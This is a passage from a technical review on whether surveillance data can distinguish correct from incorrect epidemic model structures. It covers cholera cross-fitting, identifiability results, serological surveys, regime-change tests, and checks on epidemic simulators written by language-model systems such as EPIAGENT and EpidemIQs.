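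The first two answers are fairly stable. The third moved only slightly, but it crossed 1, so the two versions give different answers on whether the November restrictions would have been enough without immunity. The fourth changed completely. In the first version, the 95% interval for the reduction in care home deaths was 17% to 64%, so readers could not have told from it that the effect might disappear. The later version also used a broader count of deaths, so changes to the model may not explain all of the difference. Its fit to care home deaths was visibly poor, with peaks that were too low and slightly late. Knock and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that hospitals may have discharged untested patients into care homes.

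The disputed structure also affects how much vaccination England needed, more in some places than others. If nobody has yet caught the virus and R0 is 2.8, a perfect vaccine given at random has to reach 64% of people, however much they vary. Variation matters once some people have been infected. Knock and colleagues estimated that by December 2, 2020, 7.6% of people in the South West and 22.3% in London had caught the virus. In the South West, bringing R below 1 at normal levels of contact would then require vaccinating 61% of the people not yet infected if everyone were alike, or 55% with a λ of 2.9. In London the figures would be 54% and 26%.

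## Can surveillance data tell a right structure from a wrong one?

Nobody knows how much Londoners varied in susceptibility in 2020, so nobody can check which of the two vaccination figures was right. In a simulated epidemic, the researcher chooses the true structure and can test whether the case counts are enough to identify it.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting is the standard experiment for testing this. The researcher simulates data from each candidate structure, then fits every candidate to every data set. If case counts can identify the structure, the model that generated a data set should usually fit it best. The researcher can also check whether the wrong models recover the true parameter values and accurately forecast the rest of the epidemic.

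Lee, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *Model distinguishability and inference robustness in mechanisms of cholera transmission*, did this with five cholera models. In all of them, people catch cholera both from one another and from contaminated water, and their immunity is temporary:

- In the exponential model, recovered people lose immunity at a constant rate, so a few lose it within days.
- The dose-response model adds a limit to the risk from water, which levels off when bacteria are plentiful.
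- The asymptomatic model adds people who spread cholera without having symptoms.
- In the gamma model, people pass through a series of immune stages, so most lose immunity after roughly the same time.
- In the waning model, susceptibility comes back gradually.

The researchers simulated two records of daily counts from each model, one covering 100 days and the other three years. They made three versions of each record: one without noise, one with random errors of about 10%, and one with the chance variation expected of a count. This gave 30 data sets.

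Over 100 days, all five models fitted every data set well, and their AIC scores were almost the same. The exponential or the dose-response model scored best in 25 of 30 comparisons. Those two had generated the data in only 12, so a modeller who chose the best-scoring model would often have chosen the wrong mechanism.

With three years of data, the model that had generated them now usually scored best, and models with the wrong pattern of immunity loss scored clearly worse. In the exponential, dose-response and asymptomatic models, immunity is lost at a constant rate, and the data could distinguish these three from the gamma and waning models. Within each group, scores typically differed by 5 or less, too little to rely on. Lee, Kelly and colleagues point out that three years of daily counts is far more than most surveillance provides.

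The estimated rate of person-to-person transmission was usually within 20% of the true value, even when the fitted model had the wrong structure. The estimated rate of transmission through water was often further off, because a model could offset too low a rate with too high an estimate of how fast the bacteria die off. More data could make an estimate worse. When the structure was wrong, the parameter for reporting and population size was more accurate with 100 days of data than with three years, probably because it shifted to compensate for the structural error.

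From 30 days of noisy data, only one of 25 forecasts got both the timing and the size of the peak right, and 11 predicted that cases would still be growing exponentially after day 100. From 50 days, 16 of 25 roughly followed the decline. Using the true model did not reliably improve the forecasts. According to the journal version of the study (2017), forecasts from noise-free data were generally good at every stage with any of the models. Noise therefore reduced forecast accuracy more than the wrong structure did, and a good forecast was not evidence that the model's structure was right. The researchers conclude that case data alone are unlikely to reveal the mechanisms.

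Lee, Kelly and colleagues also fitted the five models to Angola's 2006 cholera outbreak. The waning model had by far the best AIC, at most 2,940 against more than 3,400 for the others. But immunity lasts about 200 days in the fitted exponential model, 57 years in the waning model and 105 years in the gamma model. Few people can lose immunity during a single outbreak, so its case counts provide little information about how long immunity lasts. They do not treat the waning model's better score as proof of its mechanism, and they call for antibody surveys and measurements of bacteria in water. *Modelling the impact of climate on cholera* similarly recommends regular counts of bacteria in Kolkata's water, which would narrow the estimates of environmental transmission.

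Later experiments had similar results. In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), an automated search found the true structure in nine of ten runs when it was SIS and eight of ten when it was SIR. SIS is easy to recognize because an SIS epidemic with constant rates never dies away. But the search often returned SIR when the true structure was SEIR, because the short delay before infected people become infectious was hard to detect in ten noisy observations. *A Bayesian Modelling Framework with Model Comparison for Epidemics with Super-Spreading* (2025) simulated 100 data sets from each of five models and fitted all five models to them. The method usually identified the true model. When the true model attributed super-spreading to unusual events, the second most probable model did too, and the same was true of models with unusually infectious people.

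Cross-fitting only compares candidates, so one will come out best even if all of them are wrong for the real disease. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, propose a test that can reject a model without comparing it to another. They simulate many epidemics from the model and train a neural network to estimate how probable a data set would be under it. They reject the model if fewer than, say, 5% of the simulated epidemics are less probable than the real one. They checked the method on simulated epidemics and used it to compare theories of reinfection in a historic influenza epidemic with several waves. A model with the wrong mechanism would still pass if it could easily produce the observed curve.

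### Why a longer early record may not help

One might expect that enough weeks of data would eventually expose any wrong structure. In *Fractional Order or False Memory*, Hossain and Alam prove that this can fail during the growth phase. They study the SIR variant with memory, in which an order of 1 means no memory. While nearly everyone is susceptible, expected cases on day t are

A exp(rt) + a remainder that fades with time

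Many combinations of order, transmission rate, recovery rate and initial infections share the same A and r. Two such versions differ only in their remainders. If d(t) is the difference between their expected counts and ν(t) is the expected count under one of them, the information available for telling them apart is at most

Σ d(t)²/ν(t)

The difference between the two versions shrinks over time and the expected count grows exponentially, so each new day adds less information for telling them apart than the day before. The total never exceeds a finite number K, however long the growth phase lasts. For any test between the two versions, the probabilities of wrongly choosing each one add up to at least 1 − √(K/2), so when K is small, no statistical method can do much better than guessing.

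In their simulations, Hossain and Alam could reject a wrong order in at most 5% of runs if the data stopped two weeks or more before the peak, but in 95% to 100% once the data included the peak. With slightly noisier counts, they needed data up to the point where about 60% of the population had been infected, and with much noisier counts even the full record was not enough. The delay matters for planning because versions of the model that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by 75%.

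A modeller could also infer memory where there is none. When epidemics were simulated without memory but with a changing transmission rate, the best-fitting order was below 1, which implies memory, because the model had no other way to represent the change in transmission.

### A good match to one group and a wrong history of another

A wrong model can recover the quantity that surveillance measures and still be badly wrong about the groups that surveillance misses. In *Efficient data augmentation for fitting stochastic epidemic models to prevalence data*, Fintzi and colleagues simulated four years of weekly prevalence counts from an SEIR epidemic whose rates changed between four periods. Surveillance detected 95% of infectious people. The team then fitted an SIR model and an SEIR model, both with constant rates.

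The true prevalence stayed well inside the 95% interval of both models, and both gave an average infectious period of about 290 days. However, the SIR model greatly overestimated the number of susceptible people, partly because it has no exposed group. If both models have the same numbers of infectious and recovered people, anyone who is exposed in the SEIR model must be susceptible in the SIR model. The estimated delay before infectiousness was 211 days, so the exposed group was large. The SEIR model did better, although the true number of susceptible people was sometimes outside its interval too.

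The estimated R0 was 4.05 under SIR and 23.8 under SEIR, which correspond to herd immunity thresholds of 75% and 96%. A health department could have used either model to track current infections, but not to plan a vaccination campaign, because the thresholds differ so much.

Fintzi and colleagues also tried a particle-filter method on the same data. It failed to converge, because such methods need a model whose own simulations come reasonably close to the data. Their own method avoids this problem by using the data to guide each simulated person's history, which they present as an advantage. That is fair if the aim is to estimate prevalence. But the failure was also a warning that the model's own simulations did not come reasonably close to the data, and a modeller who used only the more robust method would have missed it.

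Narrow parameter intervals don't show that a model is right either. In another test, Fintzi and colleagues deliberately assumed the wrong population size, and the intervals became narrower as the assumption got worse.

Even a model with the right structure can fit the measured data well and give wrong estimates for the groups that weren't measured. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022) simulated an epidemic with symptomatic and asymptomatic infections, then fitted the same model to only the symptomatic and recovered counts. They ran the fit from 500 random starting guesses and kept the 65 results with an error of no more than 2.5%. These fits matched the measured counts but substantially overestimated asymptomatic infections. A Bayesian fit to the same data also matched the measured counts but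 greatly underestimated asymptomatic infections.

They also calculated how far the hidden curves can move while the measured ones barely change. If a small change in the parameters moves the measured curves by δm and the hidden curves by δh, the quantity of interest is

μ = the largest possible value of ‖δh‖/‖δm‖

where the bars denote the overall size of a change across the epidemic. In the setting they used for this test, μ was 29, so a barely visible change in the measured curves could go with one 29 times as large in the hidden curves. In a more favourable setting it was about 5. They prove that measuring one more group never increases μ.

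Gallo and colleagues fitted a nine-compartment COVID-19 model to Italian data and kept 40 fits with an error below 1.4%. The fits agreed closely on people isolated at home, hospital patients, detected recoveries and deaths, but differed widely on undetected infections. The researchers question using such a model to choose policies. All 40 fits have the same compartments and flows, so the problem lies in the parameter values. It also makes structural errors harder to find, because a model with the right structure can also give strange estimates.

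### What a survey can settle

Using more kinds of data usually helps. Dankwa, Brouwer and Donnelly (2022) analysed 26 combinations of model and data type in *Structural identifiability of compartmental models for infectious disease transmission*. They found that perfect data could generally determine more of a model's parameters when several types were used. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026) prove exactly what information is missing in one common case in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*.

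Suppose a share π of the population is immune when an SIR epidemic begins, and surveillance reports a fraction p of infections. Let C be the cumulative number of reported cases divided by the population. Actual infections are then C/p, so the susceptible share is 1 − π − C/p. Each infectious person infects others at the rate

β(1 − π − C/p) = β(1 − π) − (β/p)C

The reported curve therefore depends on the three unknowns only through β(1 − π) and β/p, so any two sets of values that agree on both give the same curve. For example:

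| | Some prior immunity | No prior immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Immune at the start | 30% | 0% |
| Infections reported | 40% | 28% |
| R0 | 1.9 | 1.33 |
| Reproduction number at the start | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Share of population infected in the outbreak | 32% | 45% |

(Bergström and colleagues print 1.14 and 24% for the second R0 and reporting fraction, which do not satisfy their own condition on β(1 − π).)

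Some policy answers are the same in both columns. For example, vaccinating a random 25% of the population with a perfect vaccine before the outbreak would bring the reproduction number down to 1. But the risk of death per infection would look about 40% higher in the first column, because the same deaths would come from fewer infections. And if the people with prior immunity had lost it before the outbreak, the reproduction number in the first population would have been 1.9.

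One good survey of either π or p removes the ambiguity, because knowing one determines the other two unknowns. Bergström and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated outbreaks in a population of 10,000, with samples of 1,000 people. A survey of immunity before the outbreak gave an average R0 estimate of 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.09. A survey at the peak, used to estimate the share of current infections that surveillance had reported, gave 1.82, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The peak survey was less precise because far fewer people were infectious at the peak than were immune at the start.

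These results assume that the SIR structure is right, the infectious period is known and reporting never changes. The survey is used to supply a missing number, so it can't also test whether the model is missing a flow, but a second survey could. In the first column of the table, SIR predicts that 62% of people will be immune after the outbreak, the original 30% plus the 32% who caught the disease. If a later survey found only 50%, the gap would need an explanation, such as fading immunity. But the survey could also undercount immunity, because antibodies can fade below the detection limit in people who are still protected.

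Bergström and colleagues also cite a proof that SIR and SIRS are indistinguishable if surveillance data cover only infectious people. An SIR epidemic with constant rates normally dies out, but it can persist if the model includes births, which add susceptible people just as fading immunity does. Suppose 2% of a population dies each year and newborns replace them. A model with no births or deaths, in which recovered people lose immunity at 2% a year, can give the same reported prevalence if its transmission rate and reporting fraction are slightly lower. Birth records would distinguish the two models where no amount of case data could.

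### Following individual patients

Records that follow the same people over time contain information that weekly totals lack. Yan, Flegg and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiability and model misspecification for modelling recurrent infections*, studied the time between a patient's first and second recorded malaria infections. One difficulty is that some patients move away or change clinics, and the records don't show it.

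Suppose patients catch malaria again at a rate λ and leave the records at a rate g. The share with a recorded second infection by time t is

[λ/(λ + g)] × [1 − exp(−(λ + g)t)]

If the model omits departures, the predicted share of patients with a recorded reinfection by time t is 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the reinfection rate. This share approaches 100% over time. If reinfection and departure each take four years on average, the true share levels off at 50%. Fitting the model without departures to ten years of such records would give an average time to reinfection of about 12 years, because patients who left look like patients who stayed healthy.

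The error is visible here because the wrong model has constant rates, so its curve cannot change shape to fit the records. It would predict recorded reinfections in 15% of patients after two years, against 32% in the records, and in 56% after ten years, against 50%. Yan and colleagues found this kind of mismatch with posterior predictive checks. A comparison of predictive errors also favoured the model with departures in every simulated case.

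Other omissions did little harm. Ignoring seasons biased the estimated time to reinfection only if the peak risk was more than 50% above average and people typically caught malaria again within six months. In a more detailed model, perfect data could determine all seven parameters, but realistic data determined only the rate of observed reinfection and the rate of departure. A simpler model with just those two rates estimated them about as well.

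Yan and colleagues then used hospital records of 68,530 malaria patients in Papua, Indonesia. Their model matched repeat infections with *Plasmodium falciparum* but predicted too few infections with other species, probably because it omitted the relapses that *Plasmodium vivax* can cause after lying dormant in the body. Checking the model against data exposed a real structural error, although malaria specialists already knew about relapse and so knew what to look for.

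Another clue came from fitting the model separately to patients who had received different drugs. The estimated average time until an infection with another species was 10 years for patients given quinine and 6 years for those given a newer drug. A drug for the first infection should not change a person's later exposure to mosquitoes. But the hospital had used quinine mainly before 2006 and the newer drug afterwards, so the difference may reflect changes in transmission over those years, which the model assumed did not happen.

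### Does β(t) drift with something the model omits?

A similar comparison can test a model whose transmission rate, β(t), is free to vary over time. If β(t) is compensating for a missing process, it should change in step with that process. The modeller can therefore compare the fitted β(t) with data not used in the fit, such as the time since people were infected or vaccinated.

In a hypothetical example, two cities of 1 million people each vaccinate 600,000, one in January and the other in July. Few people catch the disease, so a model that assumes permanent vaccine protection has 400,000 susceptible people in each city. In reality, 150,000 vaccinated people in each city lose their protection within a year, so the true number rises to 550,000. To match the cases, the fitted transmission rate has to rise to 550,000/400,000, or about 1.38, times the true rate. It reaches that level the following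 January in the first city and the following July in the second, so the two curves line up when plotted against time since vaccination. A new variant or a change in the weather would probably have raised both rates at the same time of year.

The test is much weaker if both cities vaccinate in the same month, because anything else that changed that year could explain the rise. Two quantities that both increase steadily will be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other. A wrong starting value can also make β(t) drift, as Pollicott and colleagues found with British measles data. And the test can miss a real omission. For example, if people become more cautious as their protection fades, their caution can offset the effect of fading protection and keep β(t) flat.

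A match can also support a model, as the one between cholera transmission and rainfall did in the Haiti reanalysis by Wheeler and colleagues.

*Delayed introduction, transmission variation and susceptible dynamics explain spatial asynchrony*, a study of South Korea's recent whooping cough outbreak, compared the estimated share of susceptible people with past vaccine coverage across municipalities with more than 400 cases, where the estimates should be most reliable. The two might be related if fading vaccine protection was the main cause of the outbreak, but the study found no clear relationship. This is only weak evidence against its model, since the oldest public coverage data were from 2015 and covered only three-year-olds.

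They also fitted the model to municipalities with fewer cases, holding fixed the changes in transmission they had already estimated. This is a useful check, because if β(t) were correcting for something local, it should not work elsewhere. The check would not expose an omission that affected the whole country equally, such as immunity that faded at the same pace everywhere.

### Predicting across a change of regime

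A policy change offers another test. The modeller fits the model to data from before the change, keeps the rates fixed, and predicts what happens next. Refitting β(t) afterwards could let a model with the wrong structure match the new data too.

A change in conditions can help tell two models apart only if it affects the process they disagree about. In the hypothetical city with 2,000 infections a day, the vaccination campaign would be a good test of whether infection confers immunity, because SIR predicts 1,000 infections a day afterwards and SIS about 1,600. The cut in contacts would be useless as a test, because both models predict the same immediate fall.

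The test also assumes that nothing else changes at the same time. If SIS is right but people happen to cut their contacts by 37% in the week of the campaign, infections fall to 1,000 and SIR looks correct.

Malawi's introduction of a rotavirus vaccine let researchers test models against real data. *Impact of rotavirus vaccination in Malawi from 2012 to 2022* compares four models with weekly cases at a hospital. One model assumes that everyone responds equally to the vaccine and that protection never fades. It tended to overestimate the vaccine's impact, as one would expect if either assumption is wrong. The study's preprint argues that such comparisons can test ideas about vaccine immunity.

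The four models hardly differed in overall accuracy, however. Their correlations with observed cases were all between 0.54 and 0.56, and their typical errors were similar. They differed more clearly among children aged one to four, where more weeks fell outside the prediction intervals of the two models that the researchers had fitted only to pre-vaccine data. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers fitted the other two to data up to August 2017, but the intervals of those two were about as accurate after that date as before it.

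A longer record does not necessarily make a wrong structure easier to detect. *Validating the Predictions of a Dynamic Transmission Model Using Real-World Data* compares predictions for chickenpox in Germany with 19 years of data collected after vaccination began. The model predicted the decline in cases, but for children aged one to four it predicted fewer cases than doctors' reports and insurance claims showed. The data sources differed from each other by about as much as the model differed from them, so a structural error of that size could go unnoticed.

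*Routine immunization intensification, vaccination campaigns, and measles transmission in Southern Nigeria* fits a model for Lagos State to data up to the end of 2020 and projects it to 2024. The projection uses the date of the 2022 vaccination campaign but assumes the campaign would work as well as the average earlier one. The paper calls the 2022 outbreak a predictable result of the campaign's delay. Projecting a few years ahead is a practical test, since catch-up vaccination efforts generally come one to three years apart. It is a weaker test of the model's structure, because Lagos had already had similar campaigns and the model's rates could reflect their effects.

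*SL-BiLEM* (Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to policies that change behaviour, by limiting how quickly and in what direction people's compliance with restrictions can change. When policy shifted, its performance worsened by 53%, compared with 1,142% for neural-network models. That is good evidence for limiting how a flexible rate can vary, but it doesn't show that these limits describe how people really behave.

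*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses a stricter design. The researchers gave their model the policies that a government actually adopted, but no hospital admissions after the starting date, and compared its projections with the admissions that followed. They then used it to project the effects of alternatives, such as delaying a lockdown by one or two weeks. They chose this order because nobody can observe admissions under a policy the government did not adopt. A model could pass the first step and still be wrong about the delay if the lockdown and people's own caution began together and the model overestimated the effect of one of them.

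## Can checks on structure replace checks on fit? Simulators written by AI

A modeller can also check a model's structure before fitting it to data, by asking whether each compartment and flow makes sense. This is manageable when a team builds one model over several months. But large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now write a working epidemic simulator in minutes, and a program can request hundreds of them and keep the one that best fits the data. Some researchers have therefore tried to automate the structural check too.

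### Why a search for the lowest error favours free rates

Suppose a program fits the same flow graph twice, once with constant rates and once with rates that can change every week. Constant rates are a special case of changing ones, so

lowest error with changing rates ≤ lowest error with constant rates

This holds whether the graph is right or wrong. If a program ranks models by how well they match the data it fitted them to, the ranking will never favor constant rates. Once the rates are free to vary, the ranking does little to favor the right graph either, because several graphs match the record almost exactly.

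Making a simulator more flexible can greatly improve its fit. Datta and colleagues built a system called EPIAGENT that writes epidemic simulators. Letting a simulator's rates vary over time cut its error on national COVID-19 data by four fifths, and adding a neural network roughly halved the remaining error. A search that selected only for low error would choose the neural version regardless of its flow graph.

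Testing more models also raises the chance that a wrong one passes by luck. Suppose each wrong model has a 5% chance of passing some test of fit. If a team builds three wrong models, there is a 14% chance that at least one passes. If a program writes 200, about ten will pass.

Scoring models on later weeks that they were not fitted to is a partial remedy. It penalises a model that has merely fitted the noise, but models with different structures can make much the same forecast a few weeks ahead. Their structural differences hardly matter for forecasting. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system that searches through many candidate programs and keeps those that score well. Fourteen of the resulting strategies beat the official US ensemble of COVID-19 forecasts over a three-week test covering 52 jurisdictions. This result is a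 good reason to use such a search to forecast next month's admissions, but it is not evidence about the effects of a vaccination campaign.

A model that scores well can also do much worse when conditions change. *EpiWorld* (2026) tested a neural forecaster on simulated COVID-19 epidemics. Its average error was 0.084 in conditions like those in its training data and 0.504 in unfamiliar ones. Giving it each week's policy as an input reduced the error in unfamiliar conditions only to 0.448.

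A physics example is clearer because the researchers knew the right answer. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), several programs tried to recover a hidden law with two parts, a restoring force and a damping term. Programs that searched for the best fit reached low errors with the wrong formula, and one inserted a sine wave that was not in the law. The program that recovered both parts had chosen experiments for which the candidate formulas predicted different results. Epidemic modellers can seldom run such experiments, although a vaccination campaign sometimes provides one.

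### From scenario text to simulator

EPIAGENT adds checks on structure to this kind of search. It consists of several language models with separate jobs. In the main test, they worked on a round of the Scenario Modeling Hub whose six scenarios, much like those for 2024–25, combined three vaccination policies with low or high immune escape. The system goes through seven steps:

1. Scenario text. The program reads the description of the scenarios and retrieves relevant passages from epidemiology textbooks.
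2. Flow graph. A language model proposes the compartments and the permitted transitions between them.
3. Graph check. Fixed rules reject impossible transitions, such as recovery without infection. A language model then checks the graph against the scenario and looks for a justification of every transition. If the graph fails, the program returns the errors and requests a new one.
4. Code. Another language model turns the approved graph into a simulator by completing a template. If the code crashes, it receives the error message and tries again.
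5. Calibration. A standard optimiser adjusts the rates to reduce the squared errors in infections and deaths, and in their changes from week to week.
6. Code check. The program checks that the code follows the graph, that no compartment becomes negative, that people do not appear or vanish, and that cumulative counts never fall.
7. Scenario check. A language model compares the outcomes across scenarios. More vaccination should mean fewer infections, for example. If something looks wrong, its comments guide the next version of the code.

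Datta and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the textbook passages, the language model drew almost the same simple graph for every scenario and often left out fading immunity. The passages also reduced the number of attempts it needed by about 20%. Without the written constraints, it added compartments unrelated to the scenarios. When it wrote code directly from the scenario text, it often omitted or duplicated compartments.

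These results are a fair reason to draw the graph first. A missing arrow from recovered back to susceptible is easy to see in a graph but harder to notice in code, where it is a missing term in one line.

### Three combinations of graph and result

Datta and colleagues sort the outcomes into three groups. In the first, both the graph and the result are right. In the second, both are wrong. In the third, the graph is wrong but the result looks right.

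Their examples of the two failures are the two faulty graphs mentioned at the outset, one with visibly wrong curves and one whose flexible parameters partly hid the error. The first graph lacked the loss of immunity, the same flow whose absence a free β(t) hid completely in the hypothetical city. The error was probably visible here because the rates had less freedom to compensate.

When the researchers switched off the graph check, wrong graphs led to wrong projections in over 87% of cases. They don't report the number of cases, so readers can't tell how precise this figure is. It also implies that up to 13% of wrong graphs produced projections that passed as correct.

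Whether 13% is a small risk depends on how many of the graphs are wrong. If 90 out of 100 unchecked graphs are wrong, about 12 of the wrong ones will produce believable curves, compared with 10 from the right graphs, so more than half of the believable curves will come from a wrong structure. If only 10 of the 100 are wrong, that share falls to about 1%.

### Safeguards against flexible rates

EPIAGENT keeps rates constant unless the scenario requires them to change or the simpler model fits too poorly. By default, it therefore accepts five times the error to keep its parameters interpretable. This is a sensible choice for projections, but constant rates can still compensate for errors in a model's structure. In one of the refitted Haiti models, the constant rate at which immunity fades compensated for a decline in transmission that the model left out.

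As a second safeguard, all six scenarios share the same fitted parameters. If the program fitted a separate transmission rate to each scenario, a difference between two policies might come from the fitting rather than the vaccine. The assumptions that differ between scenarios, such as vaccine uptake, are inputs that the optimiser can't change.

The third safeguard is to let fitted rates go negative, even though a negative rate is impossible. Many programmers force every parameter to stay positive. Datta and colleagues advise against this because the optimiser often pushes a rate below zero when the structure conflicts with the data, so a negative value is a useful warning. Demongeot and colleagues also got negative rates from China's case data when they assumed too long an infectious period. But in an example of EPIAGENT's output, the code squares its rates, so this warning can never appear.

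The neural version removes most of this protection. It adds a learned term, g, to the equations that come from the graph:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x, t)

Here x is the number of people in each compartment and f contains the flows in the graph. Suppose f is the SIR model, and g learns to move mR people a day from the recovered group to the susceptible one. The simulator is then exactly an SIRS model, although its approved graph still shows permanent immunity. Datta and colleagues recommend neural terms mainly for forecasting and did not use them in their main scenario tests.

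### A harmless equation and a doubtful approval

One of the errors that Datta and colleagues report seems not to be an error. They print a simulator that fitted well and call its death equation invalid, on the grounds that deaths are not a fraction of recoveries. The code calculates recoveries as γI and deaths as a fraction f of that number, and subtracts both from the infectious group:

dI/dt = new infections − γI − fγI,  dD/dt = fγI

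This is an ordinary flow from infectious to dead at the rate fγ, and the paper's own standard model has the same flow with the rate written as μ. A programmer's comment mentions "recovered that die", but nobody in the code dies after recovering. A reviewer who rejected the code on that basis would have been judging the comment rather than the mathematics. The only flaw is the name of f, because the share of infected people who die is f/(1 + f). If f is 1%, that share is 0.99%.

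The same code does break another EPIAGENT rule, which forbids any direct flow from susceptible to infectious. That rule would reject every plain SIR model. Siegenfeld and colleagues showed that an SIR model with an adjusted infectious period can give the same growth rate and final size as an SEIR model, so the rule excludes some models that would give the right answer to the question.

The treatment of vaccinated people is more worrying. Datta and colleagues list a flow from vaccinated to exposed among the invalid transitions that appear when nobody checks the graph. But this flow represents breakthrough infections, which can happen in these scenarios because the vaccine is only 65% effective. In a graph that the system approved, vaccinated people cannot catch the virus until their protection fades. The language model's review of that graph mentions the omission, but describes it as a common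 simplification and gives the verdict "valid". A modeller could partly compensate for the omission by moving only 65% of vaccinated people into the protected group, but the graph does not show whether the code does this.

That graph also represents immune escape by raising the transmission rate. The hub let teams choose how to represent escape. Raising the transmission rate can match a wave's early growth but get its size badly wrong. Suppose 20% of a population is susceptible, 80% is immune and R is 1. A new variant then escapes half of the existing immunity, so 60% are now susceptible and R rises to 3. If nobody loses immunity after that, about 56% of the population catches the virus. If a model instead keeps 20% susceptible and triples the transmission rate, R is also 3 and cases rise equally fast at first, but only 19% catch it. The approved graph does let immunity fade over time, which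 would narrow the gap in a long projection.

A free β(t) compensates in the same way, but here the modeller builds the compensation into the scenario. A rule about which arrows are permitted can't detect this, because all the arrows are permitted.

### The order of the scenarios

The scenario check mostly concerns direction. In the formal procedure, the program flags a simulator if the change between scenarios has the wrong sign. One printed example gives these results, on the simulator's own scale:

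| Vaccination policy | Deaths, low escape | Deaths, high escape |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| People aged 65 and over | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Everyone eligible | 0.065 | 0.14 |

In the simulator, deaths fall as vaccination expands and rise with immune escape, so the language model marked every scenario as consistent. Vaccinating everyone eligible prevents about 70% of deaths at either rate of escape, but the hub's estimates for similar scenarios a year later suggest a much smaller share. The language model's test checks only the direction of an effect, so it would also have accepted a reduction of 7%.

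Both models of the hypothetical city with 2,000 infections a day would also pass, because vaccination lowers infections in each, though by different amounts.

Datta and colleagues treat the sensible ordering as evidence that the simulators respond correctly to interventions, and stress that nobody programmed it in by hand. But the system sends back any simulator that lacks this ordering, so the ones that passed were bound to have it.

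The feedback can also be misleading. In the same example, the language model noted that the scenario with no vaccination and high escape had a larger fitting error, and suggested that the model of immune escape might be too simple. If that error measures the distance from recorded cases, it doesn't indicate a flaw in the immune escape model, because a scenario that never happened shouldn't be expected to match those cases. Trying to reduce the error would make the scenarios more alike.

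EPIAGENT's other main test used the mobility model that Gozzi and colleagues had compared with two other models. The system wrote a version of the mobility model, and the fitted curves followed weekly COVID-19 deaths in three places. This is decent evidence that EPIAGENT can implement a known model. But the instructions already specified the flows and how behaviour should affect transmission, so the system did not have to find the right structure.

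### A benchmark that rewards forecasts

Some of the same researchers built a system that relies much more on fit. *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?* (Guan, Datta and colleagues, 2026) presents NIMMGen, which writes models that combine compartments with a neural network. The network sets the rates, which in epidemic models can differ for every place and every week.

NIMMGen starts from a simple model and builds a tree of variations. At each step it takes the version with the lowest error on validation data and changes one thing, such as adding an exposed compartment to an SIR model. After 40 steps it returns the best version. Guan and colleagues judge the results by the typical forecast error and the share of programs that run without crashing.

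When NIMMGen had to write both the compartments and the network for US influenza, its average error was 8.09 and 89% of its programs ran, compared with 163.69 and 60% for an earlier AI system. On COVID-19 data from Bogotá, with the network supplied, the two systems' errors were 325 and 339, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

Neither measure provides much evidence about structure. Adding an exposed compartment may lower the error because the disease has a delay before infectiousness, or because the new equations are easier for the network to adjust.

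Guan and colleagues also tested the best Bogotá model on a hypothetical policy. From day 270 they multiplied its transmission rate, β, by 1 − Δ, where Δ is the strength of social distancing, and found that stronger distancing gave fewer cases and a lower peak. They say the test only shows whether the model responds sensibly. The test is also easy to pass, since almost any transmission model produces fewer infections when β falls. The results of a simulated vaccination campaign would have depended more on the model's structure. They acknowledge that researchers still need a way to verify whether each transition in a generated model has a basis in reality.

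### Errors behind a correct graph

A correct graph does not guarantee a correct simulator. In *EpidemIQs*, Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues (2025) built a system that takes a question about how disease spreads through a contact network and returns a complete scientific paper. They ran it 20 times on each of five questions, and human experts judged 79% of the runs successful. Errors of logic or method caused about 60% of the failures, and convenient but false assumptions caused about 30%.

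In one run, the system wrote its own simulation of a network whose links change over time. It updated people's states in the wrong order, so the first infected people recovered too early and the simulated outbreak was too small. A flow graph of that model would have looked correct. Another part of the system flagged the result's disagreement with the theory, but attributed it to the changing network and accepted the result. A health agency that relied on this result might have relaxed restrictions too soon.

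In some other runs, every transition was again legitimate, but one compartment held both vaccinated and recovered people. The system counted the vaccinated as former cases, which made the outbreak look larger than it was.

Even the human check seems to have missed something. One question concerned a network in which people have three contacts on average and R is 4. It asked what share of the population must get a perfect vaccine if only people with exactly ten contacts receive it. Samaei and colleagues give 11.25% as the correct answer. But an infection reaches someone with ten contacts 10/3 times as often as an average person, and that person could pass it on to nine others. Vaccinating a share f of the population therefore lowers R by (10/3) × 9 × f, or 30f:

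R = 4 − 30f

R reaches 1 when f is 10%. The 11.25% figure comes from forgetting that unvaccinated people's links to vaccinated neighbours no longer transmit the disease. The mistake is small and errs on the side of caution, but the researchers presented the result containing it as a success.

Samaei and colleagues also compared human reviewers with an AI judge. Humans gave the full system an average score of 7.98 out of ten, and the AI gave it 9.04. For simpler versions with a single AI agent, humans gave average scores between 4.6 and 6.3 on the five questions, while the AI gave between 7.3 and 8.6. The AI judge read only the papers, whereas the humans also examined the code and output. EPIAGENT's checkers do see the code, so the comparison does not apply directly to them. But it is a reason for people to review a sample of their verdicts, especially as EPIAGENT used a smaller language model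 for checking than for writing.

### Changing the assumptions and running the model again

Checking a graph against rules treats each transition as allowed or forbidden. It is often more useful to change a transition and see what happens to the answer. Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026), in *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, built a system called MechSim that does this with existing simulators. It lists a simulator's assumptions and mechanisms, then reruns the simulator with one of them changed:

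sensitivity = average outcome under the new assumption − average outcome under the old one

Unlike an ordinary sensitivity analysis, MechSim can change a model's assumptions about how people mix or how immunity works. It could therefore show that a vaccination estimate depends on the assumption that immunity is permanent, but not whether that assumption is true.

To test MechSim's policy advice, Yang and colleagues ran each policy in a more detailed simulator, which they treated as the truth, and recorded which ones did best. MechSim was given only the output of simpler models and recommended three policies. For COVID-19, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, an average of about 2.5 of MechSim's three choices were among the best policies, compared with 2.1 for the best rival method. For measles it averaged 1.8, while one rival averaged 2.2.

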